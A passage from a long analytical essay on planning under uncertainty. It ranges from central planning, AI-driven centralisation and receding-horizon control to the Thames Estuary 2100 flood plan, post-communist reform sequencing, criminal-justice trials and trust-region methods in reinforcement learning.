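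Private ownership might not have prevented the mistake. An owner who discounts future income by 3% a year values a harvest due in 160 years at less than 1% of its eventual worth, so losing a quarter of it would hardly matter. Scott himself warned that large firms simplify and standardise as eagerly as states do, although he noted that firms' simplifications have to be profitable.

### Planning as overfitting

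*Central Planning As Overfitting* (Buterin and Weyl, 2018) likens detailed planning to overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable numbers fits the noise in a small sample. A government that sets ten numbers in its tax code to suit ten past recessions could match all ten perfectly, even if half of what it matched was chance.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Weyl, an economist, therefore judge how centrally planned a system is by its number of "knobs", or settings that officials can adjust, not by how much it changes people's behaviour. Property rights restrict nearly everybody but have few knobs. A carbon tax and a cap on emissions are equally centrally planned, because each fixes one number, the price or the quantity, and lets the market determine the other. By the same standard, Buterin and Weyl count some elaborate auctions designed by economists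 as central planning.

Buterin and Weyl suggest a measure from machine learning called the *VC dimension*, because counting knobs is not quite enough when a system has many rules that all serve similar ends. The VC dimension is roughly the size of the largest set of cases for which the knobs can produce every possible pattern of outcomes. Suppose a government taxes all firms above a certain size. If 20 firms all differ in size, moving the threshold can produce only 21 patterns. The government can never tax a small firm while exempting a larger one, so its rule has a VC dimension of 1. With a separate switch for each firm, it can produce over a million patterns, and the VC dimension is 20. The separate switches let the government fit its policy much more closely to past data, but they also let it favour its friends.

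This is why a planner with little data might do better with a crude rule, just as a simple average located the burglar better when there were few crimes. But the argument weakens as data accumulate. A retailer that sets a million prices and sees the results every day can tune far more parameters than a government that faces a financial crisis once in a generation. Buterin and Weyl also admit that a system can look simple in one description and complex in another. They favour small and medium-sized experiments, and don't conclude that governments should avoid new institutions.

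### Knowledge that comes from acting

The third claim is that a planner could not obtain some of the relevant facts because they do not exist yet. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of Sony's Walkman. In 1979, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the portable tape player although the company's market research consistently found no demand for a player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so a planner with complete data on what consumers wanted in 1978 would not have found this demand.

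The example supports experimentation more clearly than decentralisation within a firm. Morita overruled Sony's staff, and a state factory could also have built a few thousand tape players to see if they sold. The advantage of an economy with many independent firms is that someone with an unpopular idea needs to persuade only one firm or investor, instead of the only authority in the country.

Hayek's argument is about who should decide, so it does not count against bold steps such as the Walkman. Suppose 100 entrepreneurs each stake 1 on a different product, with a 5% chance of gaining 30. Together they gain 55 on average, and if their chances are independent, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.6%. A planner who stakes 100 on one such product, with a 5% chance of gaining 3,000, also gains 55 on average but loses everything 95% of the time. Each entrepreneur takes the same risk with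 their own stake as the planner, but society as a whole is much safer.

A planner who financed 100 different products would be just as safe, but one authority with one model will tend to make the same mistake in all of them. Markets can also lose this protection. If every bank relies on the same forecast of house prices, their bets will fail together if it is wrong, and some of the losses will fall on people who never agreed to take the risk. The case for dispersed decisions depends on decision-makers judging differently and bearing the losses they cause, and markets don't guarantee either condition.

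### Planning inside firms, and what local actors miss

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate so well. Inside a firm, managers assign work by instruction instead of buying each task on a market. Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly, since people have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it through the market.

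*Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note by Shalizi, raises a similar difficulty for theories in which markets coordinate everything. To guarantee that supply and demand balance everywhere, the standard theory needs a price for every good at every place, on every date, and in every possible circumstance. With 1,000 goods, 100 places, 365 days and 10 kinds of weather, that is 365 million prices. Shalizi suspects that dispersing knowledge just replaces a planner's impossible calculation with unbearable transaction costs for millions of people, but calls the idea "seriously underbaked".

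Some socialists go further than Coase. According to *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that the Soviet Union collapsed because it lacked the computing power to coordinate a complex economy, and they point to Walmart and Amazon for comparison. Cosmos Institute recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network in 1962, but the authorities balked at the cost, equivalent to over a trillion dollars today. Because the Soviet Union never tried computerised planning on a national scale, its collapse cannot show which of the three claims against planning is right.

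Walmart's planning depends on markets. It buys from suppliers at market prices, profit gives it a simple measure of success, and it can detect mistakes in its plan when customers go elsewhere. Large retailers are good evidence that a central office can handle enormous amounts of data, but weak evidence that it could do so without outside prices.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge* (2005), cautioned against taking Hayek's argument too far. Local knowledge has limits too, because some facts are visible only from the centre. Suppose a drug causes a rare illness in one patient in 10,000. A village doctor who gives it to 2,000 patients will probably never see a case, however well the doctor knows them. A national register covering ten million patients would record about 1,000 cases.

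Local actors may also have no reason to count the harm they do to others. Suppose a factory saves 3 by dumping waste in a river, and the waste costs ten towns downstream 0.5 each, or 5 in total. Better local knowledge will not stop the dumping, because the factory does not bear these costs, which economists call *externalities*. The usual remedy combines central and local decisions. A central authority charges the factory 5 for dumping, and the factory's managers, who know their own equipment, work out how to avoid the charge.

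Market prices also give more weight to people with more money. In Hayek's example, tin goes to whoever will pay the most for it, who may not be the person who needs it most. Shalizi regards this as an implicit choice of values, as questionable as a planner's list of $c_j$, and would combine markets with a much more equal distribution of money.

### Does AI move the best place for control?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning knowledge that only people on the spot had into records that a company can copy and move, and by letting headquarters process far more of them.

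Their basic model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. The parties first decide how much effort to invest, for instance in learning a neighbourhood's tastes, and then bargain over the income. A manager who owns a café could run it alone if the bargaining failed, so they can expect a larger share. Who should own the cafés depends on $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Coordinating the two cafés multiplies the return on effort by $\lambda$, which is at least 1. A manager working alone would get a fraction $\alpha$ of the return they would get with headquarters.

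If a unit of effort by a manager working with headquarters on one café adds 1, the part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is

$$\text{central ownership: } \frac{\lambda}{6}, \qquad \text{local ownership: } \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The fractions come from averaging over the orders in which the three parties could join the business. Central ownership gives managers more reason to invest if $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$. It never gives headquarters less reason to invest, so this condition is enough to make central ownership the better arrangement. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the condition holds if coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60%.

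Now suppose a café is useless without knowledge of local tastes that only its manager has. If one manager leaves, headquarters can do nothing with that café, so owning it gives no advantage in bargaining. The $\lambda$ in the first expression becomes 1, and local ownership is better whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI can record the same knowledge from sales data and conversations, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the original condition applies again.

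Processing capacity works in a similar way. With $N$ similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only $K$, central ownership is better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can handle ten of them, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell shops when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to give out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each shop would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses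 fell from about half to a third. All this happened before modern AI, and chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers. The evidence shows that headquarters can take over decisions that local managers used to make, but it doesn't show how far AI will extend this.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local control. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has seen few examples. Signals take time to travel, which matters for a Mars rover that must wait at least four minutes for a reply. Laws may require a human on the spot, and local decisions may work better in turbulent times. Knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. If an independent café can buy the expertise that only a chain's headquarters used to have, it has less need to join the chain. They still expect much more centralisation overall, and warn that economic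 power may bring political power.

Cosmos Institute answers that AI cannot absorb local knowledge so completely. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A system trained on records of such meetings would have only what somebody had chosen to record. This difficulty is real but probably not permanent. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no theory could replace a driver's skill, and Cosmos Institute concedes that driverless cars now perform very well. It replies that driving is much less ambiguous than judging people's intentions, but that is a limit on what AI can currently learn, not on what any machine could learn.

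The Walkman is a stronger objection, since AI would have had no record of demand to learn from. A central system could run experiments, but it would have to decide which unpopular ideas deserved a trial. The café model leaves this problem out because it treats the gain from coordination, $\lambda$, as given. It therefore does not cover a headquarters that coordinates all its cafés around the same mistaken forecast.

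Cosmos Institute also objects that entrepreneurs who bet wrongly lose their own capital, whereas a society that dismantled its price system would make an irreversible bet for everyone. This is an objection to replacing markets altogether, which the café model does not require. If a chain lets a central system make all its decisions and the system misjudges customers, those customers can go to a rival, and other firms can learn from the mistake. As one chain controls more of the market, fewer rivals remain whose results could reveal its mistakes.

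## Planning far ahead while committing only to the next step

A firm or government that notices its mistakes early can correct them if it has not already committed all its resources on the basis of its forecast. The intermediate position is therefore to plan far ahead but commit only to the next step. Control engineers call this *receding-horizon control* or model predictive control, and have used it to run oil refineries and chemical plants since the 1970s.

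### Plan, act, measure, plan again

A receding-horizon controller repeats four steps:

1. It measures the present state.
2. It uses its nominal model to find the best sequence of actions for the next $N$ steps.
3. It carries out only the first of these actions.
4. It discards the rest of the plan and starts again.

Suppose a deviation $x$ from the target grows by half at each step if nobody intervenes. The nominal model is

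$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t,$$

where $u$ is the controller's push, and the penalty at each step is $x^2 + 2u^2$. With a long horizon, the best plan is to push back by the whole of the current deviation, which halves it each time. But the model is slightly wrong, and the true growth factor is 1.6.

| Step | Deviation the model predicts | Original plan followed to the end | New plan at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
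| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 15.4 | 0.5 |

Both controllers use the same wrong model and perform equally well at the first step. The one that follows its original plan then pushes back by 5, the predicted deviation, and the unpredicted part grows by 60% at every later step. The other controller measures a deviation of 6 and pushes back by 6. Its estimate of the growth is wrong every time, but it always starts from the true deviation, so its errors shrink as the deviation does.

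Replanning can compensate for only a limited amount of model error, because measuring the state updates the controller's estimate of the state but not its model of how the system behaves. If the true growth factor were 2.1, pushing back by the whole deviation would leave 110% of it, and the deviation would keep growing however often the controller replanned.

### How far ahead the controller has to look

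In the same system, a controller that looks only one step ahead fails to shrink the deviation. It minimises $2u^2 + x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is the next deviation. It pushes back by only half the current deviation, because its objective includes the full penalty on the push but only the first step of the benefit. Under the nominal model the deviation stays at 10 forever, and under the true rule it grows by 10% a step. If the penalty on pushes were $3u^2$, the deviation would grow by 12.5% a step even if the model were perfect. With the original penalty, a controller that looks two steps ahead pushes back by 83% of the deviation, and one that looks three steps ahead by 95%.

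Engineers can also keep the short horizon and add a *terminal cost*, a charge for the state in which the plan ends. It stands for everything that will happen afterwards. Here the best policy costs $3x^2$ at the current step, and each later step costs a quarter of the one before, so the total is

$$3x^2\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = 4x^2.$$

If the one-step controller penalises the remaining deviation by $4x_1^2$ instead of $x_1^2$, it applies a correction equal to the whole current deviation, just as the long-horizon controller does. The penalty does not have to be exact. In this example, any weight above about 1.33 stabilises the true system, though a very large one makes the controller waste effort. An agent may therefore need only a detailed plan for the near future and a rough estimate of how good the resulting state is. Simon's chess method relied on a similar estimate,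 since the player had to recognise a won position without playing out the rest of the game.

### Broad scans and close looks

In 1967, Etzioni proposed a similar compromise for public policy, which he called *mixed scanning*, that adds an occasional broad scan to small steps. He illustrated it with weather satellites. Photographing the whole sky in detail would produce more pictures than anyone could analyse, while watching only the places where storms had recently formed would miss a storm somewhere new. He suggested two cameras, one to cover the whole sky roughly and the other to look closely at whatever the first picked up.

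A government would similarly review its main alternatives from time to time, without going into detail, and make a few fundamental decisions. It would then work within those decisions in small steps. Etzioni pointed out that American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output when the Korean War began, then stayed within a fairly narrow range for years. Someone who studied only the later budgets would see the small adjustments and miss the large decision that set their level.

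Unlike receding-horizon control, mixed scanning includes a broad scan that covers options far from current policy as well as the distant future. It is also much less precise. An engineer can calculate how long a horizon must be to keep a known system stable, but Etzioni gave no comparable rule for how often to scan, and a government may not recognise a decision as fundamental until years later.

### A flood plan with trigger points

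In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) offer a more definite procedure, in which a planner sets long-term goals, commits only to short-term actions, and decides in advance what would justify changing course. For each action, the planner estimates a *tipping point*, the conditions under which the action will no longer meet the goals, and lists the actions that could replace it. The result looks like a metro map, where the lines are actions and the stations are points at which the planner can switch between them. In one illustration, two actions meet the targets for a century in every scenario, a third lasts only about five years, and a fourth lasts the century in all but one scenario. If the fourth were the cheapest, a planner could start with it and watch for signs of that scenario. The quantities to watch are called *signposts*, and a *trigger* is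 the signpost value that sets off the next action.

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, first published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, and on about 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. Because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century, the planners prepared several sequences of works for different rates of rise. These sequences could share the same early steps.

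Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners turn a threshold into a decision date. The planners project when an indicator such as the sea level will reach the threshold, then subtract the *lead time*, the years that planning and construction will take. Suppose a wall will be too low once the sea has risen another 30 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the wall will last 60 years and the decision is due in 30. If the rise speeds up to 7.5 millimetres a year, the wall will last 40 years and the decision is due in ten. A 50% faster rise therefore cuts the time left to decide by two thirds. Because of this sensitivity, Ramsbottom and Reeder place the decision at the early end of the range of projections.

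One indicator is how often the barrier closes. As the sea rises, operators have to close it against ordinary high tides as well as storms, which leaves less time for maintenance. Raising the river walls upstream lets them close it less often. Early versions of the plan assumed a limit of 70 closures a year, but Brand and Haigh now put the limit at an average of 50.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the first full revision, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what will replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency had originally favoured two options, but it kept all the options open in the revision because it found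 that their costs and benefits had moved much closer together.

Keeping options open has its own drawbacks. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options and notes that until the agency chooses one, it will need rights to land for all of them. The areas where a new barrier might go cover 11 square kilometres of an estuary where demand for land is very high.

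In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, instead of 2070. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does take 30 years, the decision to build is needed between 2020 and 2030, and waiting until 2040 could leave London with an inadequate barrier for 10 to 20 years. The officials also expect the barrier to be closing 50 times a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

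The monitoring has worked in that the agency discovered the problem decades before the barrier was due to fail. The plan's estimate of lead time was weaker. The 2012 version allowed 20 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, although the existing barrier and its associated walls had taken about 30 years to plan and build. A planner that postpones a decision until the last safe moment needs an accurate estimate of when that moment is, which also comes from a model.

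It is hard to tell whether London has done better with this plan than it would have with another. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge this, quoting an earlier argument that watching one plan over time cannot prove the method behind it unless a competing plan runs alongside. They tested their method on a model of water management in the Rhine delta, which avoids the problem but shows only how the method performs in the model.

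### What a reversible trial is worth

Suppose a government is considering a reform that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12. Committing to it outright is worth −1 on average, so the government should do nothing if that is the only alternative. But suppose it can first run a trial that costs 1 and shows which outcome it will get, and that it can then undo the reform at a cost of 3. Half the time it will keep the reform and gain 10, and half the time it will pay 3 to reverse it:

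$$-1 + \tfrac12(10) - \tfrac12(3) = 2.5.$$

The trial turns a reform that was not worth adopting into one that is worth starting. Economists call the extra value an *option value*, because it comes from being able to choose later. It depends heavily on the details:

| Change to the example | Value of starting with the trial |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| The trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time | 0.3 |
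| Waiting for the result halves the gain from a good reform | 0 |
| Reversal costs 8 instead of 3 | 0 |
| Reversal costs 10 instead of 3 | −1 |
| The trial shows nothing, and the government then adopts the reform | −2 |

An ordinary receding-horizon planner would reject even the original trial. It compares fixed sequences of actions by their average results, so it values the trial followed by the reform at −2 and the trial followed by reversal at −4, both worse than doing nothing. To calculate the trial's true value of 2.5, a planner has to account for the fact that its next choice will depend on the trial's result, as a dual controller does. Replanning lets an agent use information that happens to arrive, but does not by itself give it a reason to seek information.

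Replanning also doesn't help after a step the agent cannot undo. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents that search for a plan up to some limit, carry it out, and search again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Such agents can cope with some errors in their model. But in one example, an agent in a maze of locked doors uses its only key to get closer to a gem, when it should first have collected two more keys. After that, it cannot reach the gem by replanning. Ruling out such moves requires a long horizon, or a terminal cost that puts a high enough value on holding a key.

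Other steps cannot be divided. A partly built flood barrier keeps out no water, so London cannot build a tenth of one to see how it performs. It can still decide in stages, first securing land, then paying for designs, and only then committing to construction. Until it commits to construction, changing course costs a small part of the £20 billion.

### Reforms that do harm by halves

After 1989, the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe had to decide whether to introduce markets all at once or in stages. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland, makes the case for stages. In their model, nobody knows how well the reforms will work, and one reform is easier to undo than a whole package. Voters who would refuse the whole package may therefore agree to the first reform, since the government can reverse it if the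 result is bad. If it goes well but is of little use without the next reform, voters have a reason to accept that one too, even if it is painful. The order matters because a good early result builds support for what follows. The argument depends on the first reform being informative, since otherwise going in stages only delays the benefits.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, whose big push model also concerned moves that help only when made together, argued in *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992) that partial reform can be worse than either no reform or complete reform. Suppose a tonne of timber is worth 10 to a state factory that makes railway wagons and 6 to a private builder. The factory gets the timber under central planning, and also in a free market, where it can outbid the builder. But if the government lets private firms pay any price while holding state firms to an official price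 of 4, the builder can get the timber by offering 5, and the economy loses 4 on every tonne the builder buys.

A government that treated this partial reform as a trial of free prices would wrongly conclude that free prices do damage, which is worse than learning nothing. The two models are compatible because each correctly describes a different kind of halfway stage. A staged reform is attractive if the first stage is tolerable and resembles the final system closely enough to provide evidence about it.

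A government can sometimes design a better halfway stage. In the 1980s, China required suppliers to deliver a fixed quota to state firms at the official price, and let them sell anything extra at market prices. Under this rule, the wagon factory in the example would keep its existing timber supply, and the builder would bid for any additional timber. Murphy and colleagues contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where the state enforced these deliveries much less strictly and suppliers diverted materials from state firms.

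### What happened after 1989

The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China and Russia had started reform from very different positions, which weakens the case their results seem to make for going in stages. China reformed over many years and grew by roughly 9% a year, while Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and its output fell by about 40% over the decade. But about 70% of Chinese workers were in farming when reform began, compared with around one in seven in Russia. China could grow by moving people from farms into new industries, while Russia had to shrink old industries that already employed most of its workers.

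China's record also combines gradual and rapid change. Household farming began as a careful local experiment, then spread from about 1% of rural production teams in 1979 to 98% in 1983.

Poland and Hungary make a closer comparison. Poland freed most prices and opened its trade at the start of 1990, while Hungary continued a series of reforms begun much earlier. Output fell by nearly a fifth in both countries. Poland regained its 1989 level around 1996, several years before Hungary. Faster reform may explain Poland's earlier recovery, but so may debt relief. Poland's official creditors agreed in 1991 to cancel about half of what it owed them, while Hungary kept paying its debts in full.

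Studies of larger groups of countries have not settled the matter. In 1996, Martha de Melo, Cevdet Denizer and Alan Gelb found that countries that freed their economies further and earlier tended to have lower inflation and recover sooner. Ten years later, Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz found that faster privatisation went with slower growth. Both findings could be right, because freeing prices and selling state firms are different reforms. A government can quickly restore price controls, but recovering a factory from a new owner is much harder. According to the theory of option value, rushing privatisation should therefore do more harm than rushing to free prices.

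The comparison is still badly confounded. Countries near Western Europe, with more recent experience of markets and a prospect of joining the European Union, were more likely to reform fast and would probably have recovered sooner anyway. War and the collapse of Soviet trade hit some countries much harder than others. Causation can also run backwards, because a government whose economy is collapsing may abandon its reforms and then look like a slow reformer. With fewer than thirty countries, no statistical method can reliably separate all these influences.

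### When small trials find little

Small randomised trials may not guide governments much better than comparisons of whole countries do. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), the law professor Megan Stevenson argues that such trials in criminal justice have mostly shown how little small changes achieve. The review covers more than fifty years of trials and draws on a survey of 122 of them, each with at least 100 participants. The trials tested programmes including counselling, job training, boot camps, intensive probation and extra policing. Stevenson concludes that most programmes had little or no lasting effect, and that the occasional success usually failed when researchers repeated it elsewhere.

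Stevenson attributes this to stabilising forces, which tend to push people back towards the path they were already on. For example, a subsidised job raises employment while the subsidy lasts, but the gain often fades afterwards. Such fading is a problem for Lindblom's view that many small steps can add up to a large change. If a government improves matters by 1 unit every year, but half of the accumulated gain disappears each year, the total never exceeds 2 units.

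The trials also provide little evidence about larger changes. Researchers cannot ethically make people much worse off and can rarely afford to make them much better off, so they mostly test modest programmes. Expanding a programme can also change its effects. A voucher may help a poor family move to a richer neighbourhood, but if thousands of families use one, the neighbourhood will change. Stevenson argues that nobody can pilot a change to the whole system, so predictions about its effects rest on contested theories. This leaves reformers with three choices: programmes with immediate and direct benefits, small programmes whose benefits may be hard to measure, or systemic reform "with all its uncertainties".

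Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* disputes this reading of the evidence. In five trials, random assignment determined whether police arrested people suspected of minor domestic assault. The combined effect on reoffending was not statistically significant, but arrest reduced new victimisation by 25% on average, which most people would think worthwhile.

Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. Suppose 100 people receive drug treatment and 100 do not, and 24 of the untreated would fail a drug test a year later. If treatment cut failures by a quarter, to 18, the trial would have less than a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant result. Many non-significant results are therefore compatible with many modest benefits, though not with many large ones. But Stevenson cites an estimate that significant results can be over 30 times more likely to be published,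 so the published studies probably overstate the programmes' benefits. Stevenson relies on randomised trials because this bias affects them less than other studies.

Vital City also defends trials of policing in "hot spots", small areas with a lot of crime. Many of these trials added only 15 to 20 minutes of police presence per shift, and crime still fell slightly. Other controlled studies, with many more officers, found substantial reductions. These results suggest that hot-spot policing can work, but they also support Stevenson's broader point, because the effect of a small increase in policing was a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

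The main disagreement is about what to do when small trials are uninformative. Vital City overstates Stevenson's position by describing it as a wish to abandon pilots, since Stevenson leaves small programmes among the choices. Vital City also invokes the precautionary principle, under which those who propose a potentially harmful action must show that it is safe. The principle is a good reason not to rush into changes that are hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to prefer existing policy when that policy is doing serious harm, because waiting then harms people too.

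Some large changes can still be tested without imposing them on everybody. Vital City gives the example of age restrictions on driving. These do not suit a randomised trial, but researchers have good evidence that they reduce crime in the United States and Canada. Different places can adopt different rules in full and compare the results, much as the philosopher Jacob Barrett proposes for social reform generally. This works for driving ages because a state can change its own without waiting for its neighbours, but a state that shares a currency with the rest of the country cannot test a new monetary system this way.

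## Can an agent tell where its model is reliable?

Advice to stay where the model is reliable helps only an agent that can tell where that is. The café owner in the first section knew that the forecast for $d$ extra hours could be too high by at most $0.5d^2$, and stopped at four hours because of this limit. Most agents don't know such a limit, but they can still act on the model, compare the result with the prediction, and adjust how far they trust the model next time.

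### Testing the model one step at a time

Trust-region algorithms do this systematically. NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* gives the reason for them: a simple model of a complicated function is useful only near the point where the algorithm fitted it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It fits a model, usually a quadratic function, to the landscape around its present position.
2. It finds the step that the model rates best among those no longer than a radius $\Delta$.
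3. It tries the step and calculates the ratio
$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{predicted improvement}}.$$
4. It shrinks the radius if the ratio is low (commonly below 0.25) and enlarges it if the ratio is high (commonly above 0.75) and the step reached the edge of the region. If the step brought too little improvement, the algorithm also goes back to where it was.

The rules for updating the radius vary. In *Convergence of trust-region algorithms in metric spaces* (2024), the algorithm doubles the radius after a successful step, up to a maximum, and halves it after a failed one. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains that a low ratio typically means the region is too large, so the algorithm tries again in a smaller one where the model is more accurate.

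Suppose the café owner does not know how large the forecast's error can be, and the true gain from $d$ extra hours is $4d - 0.5d^2$. The owner's model is a straight line with the correct slope at the current opening hours, and the first radius is one hour. The slope at the start is 4, so the model predicts a gain of 4 from one extra hour. The actual gain is 3.5, which is 0.875 of the prediction, so the owner keeps the extra hour and doubles the radius. The slope is now 3, so the model predicts a gain of 6 from two more hours. The actual gain is 4, a ratio of 0.67, so the owner accepts the change but keeps the radius at two hours.

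| Extra hours now | Radius | Extra hours tried | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.875 | Accept, double the radius |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | Accept, keep the radius |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Go back, halve the radius |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept, keep the radius |

At four hours the slope is zero, so the owner stops. Four hours is the best choice on the true curve, and the owner found it without knowing how fast the model's error grows. The search included a spell at five hours that brought no improvement. An owner who began with a radius of ten hours would have lost 10 on the first trial.

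Mathematicians have proved that such algorithms approach points where the slope is zero, provided the landscape is smooth and the model is adequate. They call this "global convergence", which is misleading to an outsider. *Enclosing minima in nonsmooth optimization via trust regions of higher-order cutting-plane models* (2026) makes clear that the term refers to critical points, not to the global optimum. The café owner would still stop at four hours even if the café could earn far more by opening all night for taxi drivers.

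A quadratic model does help at some points where the slope is zero. Lecture notes from UW-Madison (2025) give the example of minimising $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ starting from the origin, which is a saddle point. A method that only follows the slope stays there, but a trust-region algorithm uses the curvature to find a downhill direction and moves to the edge of its region.

### Improvement guaranteed in advance

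The agent can compute the ratio only after it has taken the step. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) asked how far an agent can change its policy and still know in advance that the change will be an improvement. Their agent already follows a policy and has estimated the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. These estimates cover the situations that the current policy leads to. A new policy will lead to different situations, so its predicted benefit becomes less reliable the more it differs from the current one.

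Kakade and Langford's solution is to follow the new policy only with some probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. Let $R$ be the largest possible reward, $A$ the new policy's average advantage, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. They proved that setting

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)A}{4R}$$

guarantees an improvement of at least $A^2/8R$, with policies scored on a scale from 0 to $R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as one now. If $R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, the agent should follow the new policy in one decision out of 4,000, for a guaranteed improvement of 0.00125.

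Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any change of policy. Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of probability that the new policy moves between actions in any one situation, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. If $\eta$ is a policy's true value and $L$ the value that the agent predicts from its old data, then

$$\eta(\text{new}) \ge L(\text{new}) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

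The prediction accounts for the first time the two policies choose differently, but not for later differences. It can therefore be wrong only if the policies disagree at least twice, so the penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$. The café's guaranteed gain had the same form, with a benefit proportional to the step and an error that grows with the square of the step.

But this penalty is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the constant in front of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600, while the agent's predicted improvement is at most $200\alpha$. Even if the prediction reaches that limit, the guaranteed improvement is largest when the agent changes about one choice in 400, and it disappears at about one in 200.

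Schulman and colleagues called such steps "prohibitively small" and gave up the guarantee in practice. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit of 0.01 on the average relative entropy between the old and new policies, which allows up to about 7% of the probability to shift between actions in a typical situation. With this limit, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty could not get the hopping and walking robots to move forward. This is good evidence that limiting the size of each change helps, but the researchers chose 0.01 and used it in every experiment rather than measuring where the predictions begin to fail.

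### What later work has done about the guarantee

Some later researchers looked for less pessimistic bounds. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) penalises the average change in the policy across situations instead of the largest. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds how much worse a practical trust-region step can make a policy, which is weaker than guaranteeing improvement. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that its method kept a lower-bound guarantee on classic control tasks and did at least as well as the alternatives.

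The problem is worse in language model training, where each word or part of a word is a separate decision and the usual objective does not discount future rewards. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guaranteed trust region has a radius of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, which is zero when $\gamma = 1$, so the theory then permits no change to the policy.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, considered an answer 4,096 decisions long, with a reward between 0 and 1. For two very similar policies, the classical theory allows the predicted improvement to be wrong by 1,677. Their best bound reduces this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more information about how the policies differ. An error of 4.1 is still larger than any possible improvement, which is at most 1, although they describe the new guarantee as non-vacuous. If the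 policies were ten times closer, the same formula would give about 0.04, which could be useful.

The guarantee also requires the two policies to be close in every situation the agent might reach, but the agent can only check the situations it has sampled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a check can refute the assumption but not prove it.

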